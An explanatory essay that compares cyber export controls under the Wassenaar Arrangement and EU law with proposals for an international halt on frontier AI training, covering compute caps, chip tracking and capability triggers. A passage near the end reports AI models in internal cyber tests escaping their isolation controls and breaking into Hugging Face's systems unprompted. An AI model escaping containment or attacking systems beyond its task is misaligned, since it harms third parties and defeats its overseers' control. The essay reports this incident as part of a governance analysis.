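# Why controls on exporting cyber tools are weak precedents for halting AI development

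## What are cyber export controls, and why are they compared with an AI halt?

Cyber export controls require a company to get a government licence before it sends certain hacking and surveillance tools abroad. The best-known ones date from 2013, when the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls, put such tools on a shared list. People who write about AI governance now cite those controls as a precedent, sometimes to support the much more drastic idea of an international halt on training the most powerful AI models.

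People compare export controls on cyber tools with an AI halt because spyware and AI models are both software, which can cross a border without going through customs, and because governments want some uses of each while fearing others. The two subjects have also begun to overlap, since some recent AI models can help an attacker break into computers. But an export control restricts transferring a tool to someone else, whereas a halt would restrict developing it at all. How much this difference weakens the comparison depends on what one hopes to learn from it.

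### Export licences and the Wassenaar Arrangement

An export control is usually a licensing requirement and rarely a ban. A government publishes a list of items, a firm applies for a licence to export a listed item, and officials grant it, refuse it or attach conditions. According to *Export Controls and Spyware*, a policy paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (Bromley and Maletta, 2025), an application under the Wassenaar guidelines should describe the item, give its quantity, value and technical performance, and name the buyer, the end-user and the intended use. Officials can refuse because of a threat to national security or regional stability, or because the buyer might use the item to violate human rights. Even if they approve every application, they gain a record of who sells what to whom.

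Many listed items are dual-use, meaning that they have both civilian and military or security uses. States that export such goods have a reason to coordinate, because if one refuses a sale and its neighbour approves it, the first loses business and the buyer still gets the goods. The Wassenaar Arrangement exists partly to help them coordinate. By its own account, 33 founding countries approved it in July 1996, and it began work that September with a small secretariat in Vienna. It now has 42 members, including the United States, Japan, India, Russia, Ukraine and nearly all of the European Union. China and Israel are not members.

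Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement keep one list of munitions and another of dual-use goods and technologies. Any member can propose a change, but it takes effect only if all agree. They usually settle the year's changes at a meeting in December, according to Privacy International's *A guide to the Wassenaar Arrangement*, and each government then writes the new entries into its own law. The process still works despite the war between two members. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the European Commission updated the EU's list to match decisions that Wassenaar and two similar groups had taken the year before. The update covers some advanced computing chips and chipmaking equipment.

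The Wassenaar Arrangement is not a treaty, and it gives its members a great deal of freedom. Its founding document, the *Initial Elements* (1996), makes the decision to allow or deny a transfer the "sole responsibility of each Participating State". One member's refusal does not bind the others. If a member licenses a sale that another refused within the past three years, it only has to notify the rest within 60 days. The arrangement has no inspectors. Its stated aim is "greater responsibility in transfers" of arms and dual-use goods, to prevent destabilizing build-ups, and members agreed from the start not to interfere with any state's right to acquire legitimate means of self-defense.

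### How hacking tools came onto the list

For its first decade and a half, the arrangement had little to do with spyware, which is software planted on a phone or computer without the owner's knowledge to watch it and sometimes control it. That changed after the Arab Spring, the wave of uprisings that began in the Middle East and North Africa at the end of 2010. Reports emerged that Western companies had supplied surveillance tools to governments in the region that were accused of using them in serious human rights violations. *Regulating Commercial Spyware Through Export Controls* (Korzak, 2025) names Gamma International, Amesys and Hacking Team among the suppliers. Human rights groups called for international limits on the sale and export of such products.

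In 2013 the Wassenaar members responded by adding two entries to the dual-use list. One covers systems that monitor internet traffic as it crosses a network. The other covers equipment and software connected with "intrusion software", Wassenaar's term for programs built to evade monitoring or defeat protections on a device to take or change data or alter how programs run. The network monitoring entry caused little trouble, but the intrusion software entry led to a long dispute because defenders use many of the same techniques as attackers. The European Union adopted both entries quickly. The United States proposed its own version in 2015, abandoned it after protests from industry and security researchers, negotiated changes to the Wassenaar text, and applied the amended controls only in 2021.

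The campaign that led to these controls had to show only that particular firms should not sell spyware to particular governments, not that spyware should not exist. Licensing fits that complaint because it lets states refuse particular sales. It also suited the states that had to agree to it. Bromley and Maletta point out that even well-resourced governments buy some of their surveillance tools from private firms, and that they remain committed to keeping access to tools that break into devices, which they regard as necessary for national security.

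### What a training halt would stop

Developers train an AI model by adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs fit the examples and goals they have set. This takes a vast number of arithmetic operations on specialised chips, and the total number of operations is called the model's training compute. Frontier models, the most capable of their day, have usually taken a great deal of compute to train. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) cites an estimate that the compute used to train top models grew by a factor of 1.5 billion in fourteen years.

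A training halt is an agreement to stop training models above some limit, for a fixed time or until stated conditions are met. Al Ramiah and colleagues call their version a "Compute Pause Button". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains draft treaty text, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a treaty that takes effect only under certain conditions.

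A halt needs something to start it, and one possibility is a capability trigger, a tested or forecast model ability that the parties have agreed to treat as the signal to stop. Offensive cyber ability is a natural candidate. Governments might agree that once a model can break into a well-defended network with no human help, nobody should train a stronger one. Testers would have each new model attack a replica network and record how far it got. If it succeeded, or if forecasters expected its successor to succeed, the halt would begin.

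The trigger and the limit can use different measures. Tests can show what an existing model does, but nobody can test a model before it is trained, so a rule about future training needs a quantity that inspectors can measure in advance, usually compute. Al Ramiah and colleagues would also use compute as the trigger because, they argue, tests for known dangers miss unknown ones. They would use capability tests to revise the limit, which regulators would lower when better methods let developers reach the same performance with less compute.

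Either version would apply regardless of who the customer was. A company could not train a model above the limit for its own use, and a government could not train one for its intelligence service.

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that it needed a licence to export or transfer its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. The department lifted the controls on June 30, according to the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's digest *US export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lifted* (2026). The order was an export control in the ordinary sense, because it restricted who could receive the models but did not limit the size of the next model.

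### The argument against the precedent

No international agreement has ever halted frontier AI training, so researchers reason from other cases. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists some of the models that scholars have drawn on for AI institutions, including the international bodies for civil aviation and climate science, the CERN physics laboratory and various arms control agreements. Cyber export controls are an obvious candidate for such a list because they are an international attempt to restrict dangerous software.

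1. The cyber controls are transfer rules: they restrict passing a capability to someone else.
2. A training halt is a creation rule: it restricts making a capability at all, whoever would hold it.
3. So experience with the cyber controls is weak evidence about a training halt.

According to Korzak, the Wassenaar Arrangement targets only the transfer of items and not their "development, production, possession, or use". A halt, by definition, would restrict development, although the means of enforcing it could include transfer rules. Al Ramiah and colleagues, for instance, would use export controls on chips to keep the necessary hardware out of the wrong hands. Writers on AI policy already treat limiting the spread of AI capabilities and halting AI development as distinct aims. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) discusses which capabilities would be too dangerous if they spread, and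 separately discusses an "Off Switch" for AI development.

Still, the conclusion does not follow from those two premises, because one thing can be good evidence about another even when they differ in an important way. Drug trials on animals depend on this. The argument also needs the premise that the difference between transfer and creation is relevant to whatever someone is trying to infer.

### When a difference matters

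The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the standard form of an argument from analogy. One case (the source) resembles another (the target) in known respects and has some further feature, so the target plausibly has that feature too. Here the source is the history of the cyber controls, the target is a training halt, and the further feature might be the consent of major powers or widespread evasion.

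Counting resemblances and differences is a poor way to judge such an argument, because many of them are irrelevant. The encyclopedia gives an example from English law. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a customer who fell ill because of a dead snail in a bottle of ginger beer. The manufacturer could have foreseen the harm, and the customer had no chance to examine the contents. Judges later held an engineering firm liable on the same principle when its careless repair caused a lift to collapse. They did not apply it to a workman injured by a defective crane, since he had been able to examine the crane and knew of its defects. A lift resembles a crane far more than it resembles a bottle of ginger beer, but the judges treated the crane case differently because the manufacturer's duty depended on the injured person having had no chance to inspect the product.

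The philosopher Paul Bartha built a general account on this idea in *By Parallel Reasoning* (2009). He sets two conditions for a good argument from analogy. In the source, the known similarities must be clearly connected to the feature that someone wants to infer, and there must be reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target. A difference, however striking, undermines the argument only if it removes something on which the connection depended.

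Whether the difference between restricting transfer and restricting creation undermines the comparison therefore depends on the inference being drawn. Mary Hesse, an earlier theorist, required that the two cases share their "essential" properties, but the encyclopedia's objection is that which properties are essential also depends on the inference.

Spyware firms may still sell to customers in their own country because cyber export controls cover only transfers abroad. An AI halt would have no such boundary, so the exemption for domestic sales doesn't imply that AI firms could sell newly trained models above the limit at home. A halt would, however, resemble the cyber controls in needing national laws before it could bind private companies. That need depends on how governments carry out international commitments, regardless of whether those commitments concern exporting a product or developing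 it.

"Weak evidence" is ambiguous. An analogy can raise the probability of a conclusion by some amount, or it can show only that an idea deserves investigation. The encyclopedia distinguishes between the two, and also includes the familiar guideline that a modest conclusion is easier to support than a bold one. So a precedent too weak to show that states would accept a halt might still show that the question is worth asking.

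### What people infer from the cyber case

In the debate over AI, the cyber controls serve as evidence for three quite different conclusions.

The hopeful argument is that states would agree to a halt. Forty-two governments, some of them rivals, accepted common restrictions on dangerous software through the Wassenaar Arrangement, which is not a treaty, so perhaps they could also restrict dangerous AI. Al Ramiah and colleagues come close to this argument. They group Wassenaar with the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties and the American programme that sped up Covid-19 vaccines, and conclude that these cases show powerful dual-use technologies can be governed globally. They are more cautious about Wassenaar alone, which they say might provide a foundation for early coordination but would have to grow into a much stronger regime.

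Pessimists draw the opposite lesson, that a halt would fail. According to a 2026 analysis from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, some states never joined the spyware controls, others enforced them loosely, and vendors move when one country tightens its rules. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, writes that controls on intangible goods such as software and data have historically fared far worse than controls on physical ones. Both pieces are about restricting access to AI models, so anyone who uses their evidence against a halt has to extend it from the spread of models to their creation.

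The last inference is that the drafters of a halt, whatever its chances, might copy what worked in the cyber controls and avoid what did not. Al Ramiah and colleagues see Wassenaar's regularly updated lists as a template for setting and revising thresholds on computing hardware. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter from disclose.io for people who find and report security flaws, draws a warning from the dispute over intrusion software. Writing about the June restrictions on Anthropic's models, it argues that protection for legitimate security research "has to be fought for early and in public". Wassenaar's members added exemptions for reporting flaws and responding to attacks only in 2016 and 2017, after the original wording had been on the list for three years.

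## What do the cyber controls restrict, and what do they leave free?

Because the cyber controls apply only to exports, they leave firms and governments free to develop hacking tools, sell them at home and use them. The controls list the equipment and software used to create, deliver and control spyware, and the know-how for developing it, but not the spyware that ends up on a victim's phone.

National and EU lists number the Wassenaar entries slightly differently, so Wassenaar's item 4.A.5 is 4A005 in the EU. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) contains the complete EU list as of November 2025. A newer version took effect on November 20, 2026, but AEB's *Check your material master*, a software company's guide to the update, mentions no change to the entries on intrusion software. The *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) also lists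 no changes to those entries in the previous year's update.

### The entries on intrusion software

A program counts as intrusion software if it meets two conditions. First, it must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs and firewalls, or to defeat a device's protective countermeasures. One such countermeasure is sandboxing, which confines a program so that it cannot reach the rest of the system. Second, the program must either extract or change data, or make another program depart from its normal course and run instructions from outside.

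A phone implant that hides from security software and copies messages meets both parts of the definition. A backup app also copies messages, but it doesn't hide or defeat any protections, so it does not count. The definition excludes debuggers, which programmers use to find faults in code, and software that owners install to track a lost device.

Five entries in the EU list concern intrusion software directly.

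| Entry | What needs a licence for export |
|---|---|
| 4A005 | Systems, equipment and components specially designed to generate, command and control, or deliver intrusion software |
| 4D004 | Software specially designed to do the same |
| 4D001.a | Software specially designed to develop or produce the software in 4D004 |
| 4E001.a | Technology for developing, producing or using the systems and software above |
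| 4E001.c | Technology for developing intrusion software itself |

Suppose the police want to read a suspect's messages. They use one program to generate an implant for his phone, a second to send it through a flaw in a messaging app, and a third to control the implant and collect what it copies. Entry 4D004 covers all three programs, and 4A005 covers any servers specially designed for these tasks, but no entry covers the implant itself.

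If the list included intrusion software itself, a traveller with an infected phone might be exporting a controlled item at every border, and an antivirus company might need permission to send a malware sample to a colleague abroad. The omission does little for companies that sell complete spyware systems, because their customers need the control software as well as the implant. It matters more to sellers of exploits, which are pieces of code that take advantage of a particular flaw. An exploit can itself be intrusion software, and then none of the five entries covers the code alone, though entry 4E001.c might still cover a document that teaches the buyer how to write such code.

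Other entries cover related kinds of surveillance, including equipment that intercepts mobile phone signals (5A001.f) and tools that get past a device's lock and copy the raw contents of its memory (5A004.b). A note to the software entry accompanying 5A004.b again excludes intrusion software.

The 2013 network monitoring entry, now 5A001.j, is narrow. It covers only systems that can analyse traffic on a network as large as a national internet backbone, extract content such as messages and attachments, and index the results. The system must also be specially designed both to search by personal details, such as a name or email address, and to map a person's relationships. A system that can search the traffic but not map relationships is outside the entry.

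### What "development" means in an entry

Entry 4E001.c covers "technology" for the "development" of intrusion software, and the list gives both quoted words special definitions. The entry is easy to misread as a limit on developing the software.

"Technology" means the specific information that someone needs to develop, produce or use a product. It includes blueprints, formulae and manuals, and since the 2025 update it has expressly included algorithms. It can also take the form of training or consulting. "Development" means all the work before serial production, from early design research to prototype testing. Entry 4E001.c therefore covers the information a person would need to design and test intrusion software.

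The list prohibits nothing by itself. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) requires authorisation when a listed item leaves the EU. It also has rules on goods that pass through the EU in transit and on deals that EU brokers arrange between other countries. An engineer in Milan who uses the information in 4E001.c to build spyware is doing the work that the entry describes, yet she needs no licence unless she does something like email that information to a client in Dubai.

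The broad definition of "development" makes the export rule stricter. It covers early design work, so a company cannot avoid the control by sending rough plans instead of a finished product. But the definition only adds to what the company needs permission to send, and doesn't restrict what it may do in its own offices.

The Wassenaar Arrangement's founding document gives its control lists the objective of "preventing unauthorised transfers or re-transfers". Members also promise that the arrangement "will not impede bona fide civil transactions" and that it will not obstruct states in acquiring "legitimate means with which to defend themselves". The promise about self-defence matters for spyware because governments are its main legitimate customers.

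In the founding document, members undertake to ensure that their transfers do not contribute to "the development or enhancement of military capabilities" that would undermine regional and international security. They hope to influence what other states can build by withholding supplies from foreign buyers, but the document does not commit any member to limit what it develops itself.

### An Italian firm and its customers

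A hypothetical firm in Milan writes a tool for breaking into phones, made up of an implant and the software that builds, delivers and controls it. EU export rules treat the firm's activities, and those of an intelligence service that does similar work, as follows.

| Act | Does it need an export licence? |
|---|---|
| The firm writes the tool | No |
| It sells the tool to the Italian police | No |
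| It sells the tool to the Spanish police | Normally no |
| It sells the tool to the police of a state outside the EU | Yes |
| It trains a foreign engineer | It depends on what it teaches, and where |
| It publishes a paper on its methods | No, but sending a draft abroad first may need one |
| The Italian intelligence service builds its own tool | No |

The first two acts involve no export, but other laws still apply. Italian surveillance law determines when the police may use the tool, and criminal law may punish people who make hacking tools for unlawful purposes.

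The sale to Spain stays within the EU. Regulation 2021/821 requires a licence for transfers between member states only for a shorter list of especially sensitive goods, such as stealth technology and some missile and nuclear items. That list does not include the intrusion software entries. The firm must state in its sales documents that the product is subject to control if exported from the EU. Italy could still require a licence if the firm knew that the Spanish buyer was going to send the tool outside the EU.

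The firm needs a licence from the Italian authorities to sell outside the EU, even if the buyer is a reputable police force with a court order. It could not safely avoid this rule by keeping the software on a server in Milan and giving the foreign police a password, because the regulation's definition of an export includes making software available electronically to people outside the EU.

The controls on technology do not apply to basic scientific research or to information "in the public domain", meaning information that its owner has released without restricting its further spread. Anyone may therefore send a published paper anywhere, but emailing an unpublished draft to a journal in another country could count as exporting controlled technology, because the draft is not yet public.

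The Dutch government took that view of bird flu research in 2012, when it required the virologist Ron Fouchier to get an export licence before sending the journal *Science* a paper on how a strain of the virus could spread between ferrets. A district court sided with the government in 2013, but an appeal court set the judgment aside in 2015 without settling the question. The exemption for reporting security flaws would cover the Milan firm if it sent such information abroad to help a foreign manufacturer fix its product, which is one common reason for sending it.

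The intelligence service can hire programmers, build an implant and a control system, and use them without any of these steps counting as an export. If it bought the tool from a foreign company, that company might need a licence from its own government, but the service would not need one to buy it.

### Training a foreign engineer

Customs officers can help enforce export controls on physical goods, but knowledge can be shared with a foreigner in the same building, which makes it hard to define what a rule on transfers should cover.

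Suppose first that the engineer works for a foreign police force that has bought the tool under licence. The firm can teach him to install and operate it without a second licence, because the list exempts the minimum information necessary to run a product already approved for export. The exemption doesn't cover teaching him to write such tools himself. If the firm did that by email or video call while he was in his home country, it would be exporting technology under 4E001.a or 4E001.c and would need a licence.

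If he travels to Milan for the course and takes no controlled documents home, the firm exports nothing. The European Union regulation's rules on technical assistance apply instead. Technical assistance means support such as instruction, advice or the passing on of skills, and since 2021 it has included help that an EU firm gives to a resident of another country who is visiting the EU.

The rules on technical assistance are much looser than those on exports. A firm needs authorisation to assist with a listed item only if officials have told it that the item may be intended for one of three uses: weapons of mass destruction, military use in a country under an arms embargo, or use as parts for illegally exported military goods. The surveillance of dissidents is not one of them. If the firm itself knows that the item is intended for one of the three, it must tell the authorities, who then decide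 whether to require authorisation.

Member states may add to these rules. According to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Information Note* (2026), Italy also applies them to unlisted items, and requires a firm to notify the authorities even if it only has grounds to suspect one of the uses. Even so, in many cases where a teacher in Milan would need a licence to email a visiting engineer the slides from an ordinary course on writing spyware, she could lawfully teach him the course in person.

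The United States has a stricter rule. Under its Export Administration Regulations, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country has made a "deemed export" to that person's country. Source code is a program as programmers write it, and a company can release it by letting someone read it or by explaining it aloud. The rule does not cover object code, the version a computer runs, because that version reveals much less about how the program works. The rule also does not apply to foreigners who have permanent residence or refugee protection in the United States.

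The rule treats showing material to the employee like sending it to the country of the employee's most recent citizenship or permanent residence. If the company would need a licence to send it there, it needs one before the employee sees it, unless one of the regulations' exceptions applies. The EU has no general equivalent, so a foreign engineer who lives in Milan and works for the Italian firm can read its source code at his desk without a licence.

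A deemed export rule comes close to restricting development, because the foreigner who needs to see the code may be one of the people writing it. An American spyware company might have to wait for a licence before a foreign hire could start work, and could lose the hire if officials refused. A European firm can face similar delays if it splits a project between Milan and an office outside the EU, since sending controlled designs to that office is an export. These rules can make development slower and more expensive. But a company that staffed the whole project with its own country's citizens, in one building, could develop the same tool without a licence.

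### The EU's catch-all clause

The list leaves out the implant, and it can also omit surveillance products that nobody had thought of when the members last revised it. In 2021 the EU addressed the second gap with Article 5 of the regulation, a catch-all clause for unlisted "cyber-surveillance items". These are dual-use items specially designed to watch people secretly by monitoring, extracting, collecting or analysing data from information and telecommunication systems.

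An exporter needs a licence for such an item if the authorities have told the exporter that the buyer may intend to use it for internal repression or for serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. If the exporter discovers such an intention through its own checks, it must inform the authorities, who decide whether to require a licence. The listed entries would not cover a sale of the Milan firm's implant without the control software, but this clause could.

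Member states may go further and require a licence whenever the exporter has grounds for suspicion. The Official Journal of the European Union records that nine of the 27 had done so by May 2026, including Italy, Sweden and Hungary, and that Belgium had done so in part. Germany, France, Spain, Greece and Cyprus had not. Germany has instead used another power in the regulation to put some products on a national control list, including monitoring centres that let police intercept communications through telephone companies. This control does not cover exports to other EU countries or to a group of partner countries.

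The catch-all clause covers unlisted products based on the buyer's purpose, but it still applies only to exports from the EU. Even if the Milan firm knew that a police force in another member state planned to use the implant against journalists, Article 5 would not require the firm to seek a licence, because the implant would never leave the EU.

### Spyware in the hands of EU governments

That case is close to what has happened in several EU countries, although the best-known supplier, NSO Group, is Israeli. NSO makes Pegasus, spyware that can take over a phone and read its messages. According to Korzak, a 2021 investigation by an international group of journalists, the Pegasus Project, indicated that several member states had used NSO's products "without triggering export control frameworks".

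EU export rules could not have stopped these purchases, because for the EU they were imports. Only Israel, as the exporting state, could license or refuse the sales. Israel is outside the Wassenaar Arrangement but has generally adopted similar controls in its own law. However, Korzak describes its rules on intrusion software as less stringent than those Wassenaar members agreed in 2013.

The European Parliament set up a committee of inquiry into Pegasus and similar spyware in 2022. NSO's representatives told the committee that the company had sold Pegasus to 14 member states and had since ended its contracts with two of them. The committee focused on the use of spyware in Poland, Hungary, Greece, Spain and Cyprus. Its 2023 report described how authorities had targeted opposition politicians and journalists in Poland and Hungary. According to Korzak, the committee found that several states,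 inside and outside the EU, had used Pegasus in violation of EU law.

A government that buys spyware and uses it against its critics may violate their rights to privacy and free expression, but it does not break export law by doing so, because the cyber controls contain no rule about how a buyer uses a tool at home. At most, an exporting state can consider the likely use before it approves the sale. The inquiry's findings are therefore not evidence that governments evaded the EU's cyber controls.

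In its June 2023 recommendation, the Parliament accepted that member states could keep using spyware, but said they should do so only in exceptional cases and for a limited time. It also set conditions for continued use, including a thorough investigation of alleged abuses and the repeal of any export licences that did not comply with EU rules.

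## What would an AI training halt restrict, and how would it be checked?

The most detailed proposals for a training halt would cap the compute that anyone, including a government, may use to train a model. Inspectors would check compliance mainly by tracking AI chips. Other proposals, including one the head of Anthropic made in November 2026, would slow AI development without stopping it.

### The 2025 draft agreement

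Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, wrote *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The paper defines artificial superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Its draft agreement would have a coalition led by the United States and China prevent anyone from building such AI until developers could do so safely, which might take decades. People could keep using existing models.

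The draft sets two limits on training compute, counted in arithmetic operations.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Allowed with the coalition's approval and monitoring |
| Fewer than 10²² | No approval or monitoring |

The upper limit is low by the standards of recent models. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train (Belfield, 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*), 20 times the limit. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times the limit. The drafters chose a low number because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model, and they think setting the limit too high would do far more harm than setting it too low. The parties could change both numbers later.

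To enforce these limits, the coalition would find existing AI chips, track new ones as they leave the factory and monitor how their owners use them. Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or the equivalent in other AI chips, outside a monitored facility.

A small unmonitored cluster could break the rule on seeking approval without breaking the rule on chips. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40 per cent of that. At that rate, 16 chips would pass 10²² operations, the threshold for seeking approval, in less than three weeks. They would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so a group that stayed within the chip limit could hardly train a prohibited model unless it linked several such clusters together.

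The draft would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence, as well as research that would make the agreement harder to verify. Limiting compute isn't enough, because better algorithms can make a model more capable without it using more compute. The coalition would look for violations by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. The cyber controls contain nothing similar, since they leave a researcher free to use even controlled know-how domestically.

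The drafters believe a halt must cover every country, because if only the cautious ones stopped, others would overtake them. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, its nearest Chinese competitor might catch up in about six months. The coalition would offer countries that joined security benefits and access to AI infrastructure. It would deny non-members AI chips and the materials and equipment for making them, and could also impose sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, it would disrupt a non-member's attempt to build superintelligence.

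The drafters acknowledge that the agreement would require considerable sacrifices from its members. They would forgo useful AI capabilities, impose losses on industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors, and the United States would give up its lead in AI.

### What inspectors could see

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), an earlier paper by three of the same researchers, examines what authorities would need to enforce a halt. It lists 35 measures and rates the technological readiness of each. A measure is rated "high" if it faces no technological hurdles, "medium" if it needs significant work, and "low" if it has no working prototype or if important aspects of it remain undefined.

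Measures that involve counting or looking at physical objects rate highly. These include tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres and watching for the construction of new chip factories. Verifiably shutting down a chip factory also rates highly, since other states could check satellite images and monitor the factory's electricity consumption.

A halt would be easier to check because few companies make advanced chips. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. He proposes giving every advanced chip a unique identity in a registry, recording each change of owner, and having auditors check at random that chips are where their owners claim. If a chip were missing, the auditors would at least know its last recorded owner.

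Power consumption can help reveal the largest projects, because a data centre that draws a gigawatt, as much as a large nuclear reactor produces, is hard to conceal. But a developer could reach the draft agreement's upper limit of 10²⁴ operations with far less power. On the assumptions used above, about 1,000 H100s could do it in a month, drawing only one or two megawatts with their cooling, which is less than many ordinary factories use. Inspectors who relied on electricity records would therefore miss some data centres big enough to break the agreement, which is why the draft depends so heavily on tracking chips.

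Inspectors would find it harder to establish what chips are doing than to locate them. The same data centre can train a new model or run an existing one for customers (inference). The draft would ban large training runs but allow inference on existing models, so inspectors would have to tell the two apart. At first they would need continuing physical access to the chips. They might also classify the work from outside by measuring, for example, power use. Belfield describes another technique, in which an auditor sends mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips. If a chip does not respond in time, it may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about the work itself, which protects the company's secrets.

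Chips that could report or limit their own use would make inspections less intrusive. But Barnett and colleagues rate such mechanisms low for readiness. They give the same rating to monitoring by software, which they think a developer might subvert more easily. They conclude that most of the halt plans they assessed depend on some measures with low readiness.

Even with a complete record of the world's chips, inspectors could not see a researcher thinking of a better algorithm, and they might not find a copy of a model that someone had made before the halt. A developer can also improve an existing model by post-training (further training after the main run), which may take much less compute. Barnett and colleagues therefore treat restrictions on training, post-training and inference as separate capacities. A ban on new training would do little about a dangerous model that already existed,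 so the authorities would have to control who ran it.

The paper's simplest alternative is to stop making AI chips. States would need to confirm only that a few dozen advanced factories had stopped producing new ones, without having to identify what a chip is doing. Existing chips would stay in use, though, so the plan's effect would depend on how early governments adopted it. In July 2025 the paper cited forecasts that the world's AI compute would grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030.

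### How a halt would end

An export control can stay in force indefinitely because officials can still approve individual sales. Participants in a training halt would give up the benefits of further training for as long as the halt lasted, so they would want to know what would end it.

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) assumes an agreement between China and NATO members that caps training compute. The parties could end it gradually by raising the cap each time they met an agreed condition. He judges possible conditions by how accurately they track the danger, whether the parties can verify them, how much sovereignty they preserve and whether earlier treaties have used them successfully.

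These aims conflict. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify, but the danger may not have passed by then, and developers could spend the halt preparing to train much larger models as soon as it ended. A council of AI safety experts might judge the danger more accurately, but governments might distrust it because they could disagree with the experts about how much risk to accept or whether mass unemployment matters as much as a rogue AI system.

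Finke recommends a halt of fixed length and a new organisation, set up at the start, that would decide by the end what conditions would make further development safe. Governments could then sign without first agreeing on what safe AI requires, although this postpones the hardest decision.

He would also let a state withdraw in extraordinary circumstances after giving four months' notice. He chose four months because the quickest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. If a country outside the agreement obtained enough chips to catch up and started building a data centre for them, members could leave in time to stay ahead. The same notice period would apply to a member that withdrew for a bad reason, so the others would have only four months to respond.

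### How a cyber trigger would work

The draft agreement's cap would apply from the start, regardless of what existing models could do, so it would not need a capability trigger. OpenAI already uses something like a capability trigger for its own models.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first written in 2023, ranks models by their dangerous abilities, and its highest level is "Critical". According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, a model can reach this level for cyber ability if it finds and builds working zero-day exploits against many hardened systems without human help, or if it plans and carries out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.

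At the "High" level, one below Critical, OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it deploys a model. At Critical, it also needs safeguards while it is still developing the model. Neither level bans training outright. Reaching Critical can halt OpenAI's work on a model only until the company has the safeguards its framework requires.

OpenAI applied the higher threshold in 2026. On August 7 it announced that it "cannot rule out" that its forthcoming model Astra had critical cyber abilities. It isolated the test environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and halted work on Astra that did not meet the new controls. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the first model to meet the threshold. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards for Astra's release and did not abandon the model.

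A treaty could borrow OpenAI's definition of the ability but would need a different consequence for crossing the threshold. Once a model crossed it, every party would have to stop training stronger models, even a company with excellent safeguards.

The parties would also have to agree on how to run the tests. OpenAI found that Astra could carry out such attacks "with the right tools and access", so a tester who withheld those tools might conclude that the model was below the threshold. A government that wanted to keep training would have a reason to prefer tests without them.

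A treaty would also have to specify how certain testers must be that a model has the ability in question before a halt applies. OpenAI restricted its work when it could not rule out the ability, 25 days before confirming it. If a treaty used the same threshold, an ambiguous test result could stop AI development in dozens of countries. If it required confirmation, developers could continue training while testers argued over the result.

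### The timing problem

An official considering an export licence for spyware normally has an existing product to assess, but a model's abilities can be measured only during or after training. Astra already existed when OpenAI confirmed that it had reached the Critical level, so a halt that began then could have prevented only its successors. Belfield points out that developers sometimes discover an ability only after releasing the model.

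Restricting models only at release would also miss harm they cause while still in the laboratory. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes an incident during internal cyber tests in the summer of 2026. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full ability. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to target it. An export licence would not have covered these tests, because OpenAI was not transferring the models to anyone.

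A rule that aims to prevent a dangerous model from existing must therefore act before anyone can measure the danger. One option is to rely on a forecast, and Belfield suggests that a company planning a large training run should first submit a structured argument that the run would be acceptably safe, including the abilities it expects the model to have. Regulators might eventually have to approve the run, as they do for rocket launches. But the company would usually know more than the regulator about its own methods, and it would have an incentive to make the forecast reassuring.

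Testers can also examine unfinished versions of a model while training continues. They may catch a dangerous ability early, but by then the developer has at least partly created it, and someone could steal that version.

Compute is easier to regulate in advance because a developer has to plan how many operations a training run will take, and inspectors can compare the plan with the chips available. But compute is only a proxy for ability, so a limit on it will stop some harmless models and may allow a dangerous one trained more efficiently. Finke expects models to keep improving under a fixed cap as algorithms and training data get better, so even a cap below what developers now commonly use would slow progress without stopping it.

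A mistaken halt would also be hard to recognise, because governments that prevent a training run may never find out whether the model would have been dangerous. When officials wrongly refuse an export licence, the firm still has its product, so experts can examine it and challenge the decision.

### Amodei's waiting period

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that developers can build it safely if they slow down. Two months earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that progress under a slowdown "will still seem fast".

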